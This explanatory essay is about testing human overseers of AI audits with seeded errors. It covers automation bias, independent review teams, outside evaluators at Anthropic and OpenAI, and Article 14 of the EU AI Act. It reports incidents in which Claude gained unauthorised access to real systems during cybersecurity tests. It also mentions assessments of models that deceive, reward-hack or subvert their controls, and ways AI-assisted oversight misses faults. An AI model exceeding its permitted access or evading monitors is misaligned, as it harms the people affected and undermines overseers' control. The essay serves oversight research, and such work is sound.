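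Rating individuals takes far more seeds. Buser and colleagues found that an airport needs about 100 projected threats per officer to reach a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people rather than chance. They recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, and that took 214 threats on average. Officers at this airport saw about 345 in six months. Few people who oversee AI audits would see close to that many seeds, so an audit team should use seeds to test its procedure rather than to rank its staff.

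### Whether seeds resemble real faults

If overseers can recognise seeds, their scores will be a poor measure of how they handle real mistakes. Airport officers have said that they sometimes detect a projected threat because it looks artificial. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, measured how much this matters by having 83 officers search images from a large European airport. In about one in six projected images, the threat lay at an odd angle to the things around it, such as a bomb lying askew in a tray where the laptop, watch and belt were neatly aligned.

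Officers found threats at odd angles more easily, but the effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that removing the odd angles would raise the airport's overall miss rate from 11.7% to 12.8%. Threats that seemed to pass through solid objects, such as the heel of a shoe, were no easier to find than others.

Seeds, or deliberately planted errors, may be harder to disguise in text. An overseer who has read hundreds of the assistant's verdicts might notice a seed from a slight change in wording, though no study has measured how often this happens. An audit team could test its seeds by mixing them with the assistant's real mistakes and asking people outside the review to tell them apart. If those people do much better than guessing, the seeds need to be more realistic.

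Overseers may also learn to recognise particular seeds. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, officers caught a growing share of projected threats over the four years, reaching around 90%. The officers may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since each library held about 1,000 and the airport had to replace only a tenth of them every year. The data could not show which explanation was correct. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

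The assistant's past mistakes are realistic errors to plant when testing overseers, but somebody noticed all of them. Unnoticed mistakes are probably harder to catch, and a team cannot plant a type of error it has not thought of. Rewarding overseers for catching planted errors could also encourage them to look for signs that an error was planted rather than for errors in general.

Quick feedback also has a risk. Buser and colleagues point out that an officer who learns that a bag contains no projected threat may wrongly conclude that it contains no threat at all. Similarly, an overseer who reports a suspicious transcript and learns that it was not a seed might drop the suspicion, even though this is when the team should investigate it.

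### Training and accountability

Seeded errors can also train overseers, because people seem to learn more from seeing an assistant fail than from hearing that it might. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Everyone knew that the aid could be wrong, but only half of them saw it make mistakes during training. Those who had seen mistakes later checked more of the information needed to verify its diagnoses, but still not all of it.

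The people who accepted a wrong diagnosis in this experiment tended to have checked least, so the training would plausibly prevent commission errors too, but 24 participants are too few to show this reliably. The benefit may also fade. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model of attention, trust recovers after a failure, so using seeds regularly might work better than one training session.

Whether accountability reduces automation bias depends on what people are accountable for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, used a simulated flight task like the one in their earlier experiment with students. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors than students with no such expectation. Making them answer for their response times or for the joystick task did not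 reduce these errors.

The 1998 study of pilots found no such benefit, but with only 25 participants it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the pilots may already have felt responsible for the aircraft.

Tracking how many transcripts each overseer clears per day rewards speed, and the 2000 experiment gives no reason to expect that this will reduce errors. Holding overseers accountable for accuracy is harder because someone has to know which of their decisions were right. Seeding errors lets a team know this for at least some decisions.

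### Judging some cases without the assistant

Seeds test for mistakes the team can imagine. To find other kinds, the team can draw a random sample from all the transcripts and have people judge it without seeing the assistant's verdicts, flags or hypotheses.

Suppose the overseer reads 300 of the 10,000 transcripts this way, which takes 25 hours. If the assistant wrongly clears 3% of all transcripts for some unforeseen reason, the sample will contain about nine of them, and almost certainly at least one. But if it wrongly clears only ten transcripts, as in the earlier example, the sample has about a one in four chance of including any. Unassisted samples are therefore useful for exposing common mistakes but often miss rare ones. They also give overseers regular practice at searching without the assistant, which may slow the loss of skill that Bainbridge described.

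A second team offers more protection if it works separately. Two teams that each miss 30% of faults would both miss 9% of them if their misses were unrelated, but 19.5% if the misses had a correlation of 0.5. Teams that read the same transcripts and start from the same list of hypotheses are likely to miss many of the same faults. The second team should therefore write its own tests, and neither team should see the other's findings until both have recorded their own. Skitka's experiment with two-person crews suggests that just adding a colleague may achieve little. No experiment has compared separate and shared teams in an AI audit.

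A second assistant from another model family costs much less than a second team. Studies differ on how much changing the family helps, so it makes sense to test several candidates on the same known faults and choose the one that misses the fewest of the faults the first assistant missed. The second assistant should not see the first one's verdicts, because AI models can also accept a false assurance without checking it. People can read the cases where the two verdicts differ. As with confidence-based routing, this leaves cases where both assistants make the same mistake unread, so the unassisted sample should include cases where their verdicts match.

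### What outside evaluators checked in late 2026

Outside evaluators have less reason than a company's own staff to accept its conclusions, but they can check only what the company lets them see. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. All three work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They judged the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

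Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from the internal version of the risk report, so they did not read the underlying transcripts or repeat the tests. The section they reviewed runs to more than 60 pages in the version Anthropic published. A reviewer who starts with a finished argument of that length is in much the same position as an overseer who sees the verdict first. The reviewers evidently did not just accept the argument, but they would have had little chance of noticing a fault the company had left out of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review and did neither.

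METR has since had more access. According to a Japanese press account, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic announced on October 15 that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk team, and that Anthropic would have no veto over what they published.

In November, METR published two assessments that drew on extensive non-public data. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from AI-automated research was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's companion *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.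 Greater access probably strengthened METR's check, but readers can verify less of the reasoning behind it.

Just preparing evidence for outsiders can expose a mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts for cases where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic reported three incidents in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, staff noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident.

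This is direct evidence of an omission in an AI-assisted investigation, though it doesn't show that anyone trusted the agent too much. Anthropic says it relied on the agent because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose incidents quickly. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others as severe. The four known incidents work like seeds, and catching all four is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a miss rate of up to 53%. The evidence is weaker still if the team designed the scan with those four incidents in mind.

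On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the company's first outside assessors as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks from early December to examine how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). They can see selected evaluations, many past transcripts and the models' raw written reasoning.

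OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The assessors will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce takes no payment for the work.

Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will send six staff to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and at whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

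OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but agrees that the access falls short of the promise.

These assessments could expose a poor test or an unreliable AI judge, but neither Transluce nor Apollo Research lists an aim of measuring how often OpenAI's human reviewers catch a wrong verdict. A seeded-error test would be a natural addition, and outsiders would be well placed to run it because they could keep the list of planted errors from the reviewers.

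### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This includes enabling overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, to their knowledge, the first that any EU law has named explicitly.

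Awareness alone is a weak remedy. Warnings did not prevent over-reliance in the Google DeepMind study, and teaching students about omission errors did not measurably reduce them. Laux and Ruschemeier add that the duty to enable awareness falls on the supplier, while the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. A supplier that puts a warning on the screen still can't stop a customer from giving each overseer 500 cases a day. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

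The rule is still defensible because it makes suppliers consider how people will behave, and other requirements support it. Article 14 also requires that overseers can understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign competent people to oversee them. A more specific rule might have required a poor remedy. In 2021, for instance, lawmakers could easily have required an explanation with every output, which later experiments suggest would often not have helped. "Awareness" can also come from testing. An overseer who learns that they missed 12 of 62 seeded errors has a much more useful awareness of the problem than one who has only read a warning.

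Most audits of AI models probably fall outside Article 14. It covers only high-risk systems, which the European Commission expected to make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. These systems are used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, and an AI assistant that reads a chatbot's transcripts for its developer doesn't obviously belong to any of them.

The rule also does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that amendments now in force have delayed it until December 2, 2027 for high-risk systems in the areas the Act lists. For AI that serves as a safety component in products already under EU safety law, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*.

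The delay is meant to leave time for technical standards. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that these standards refer to the latest research on automation bias and hold both suppliers and users responsible. A standard could, for example, require organisations to measure what share of deliberately planted errors their overseers catch, which would also give regulators some cases with known right answers.
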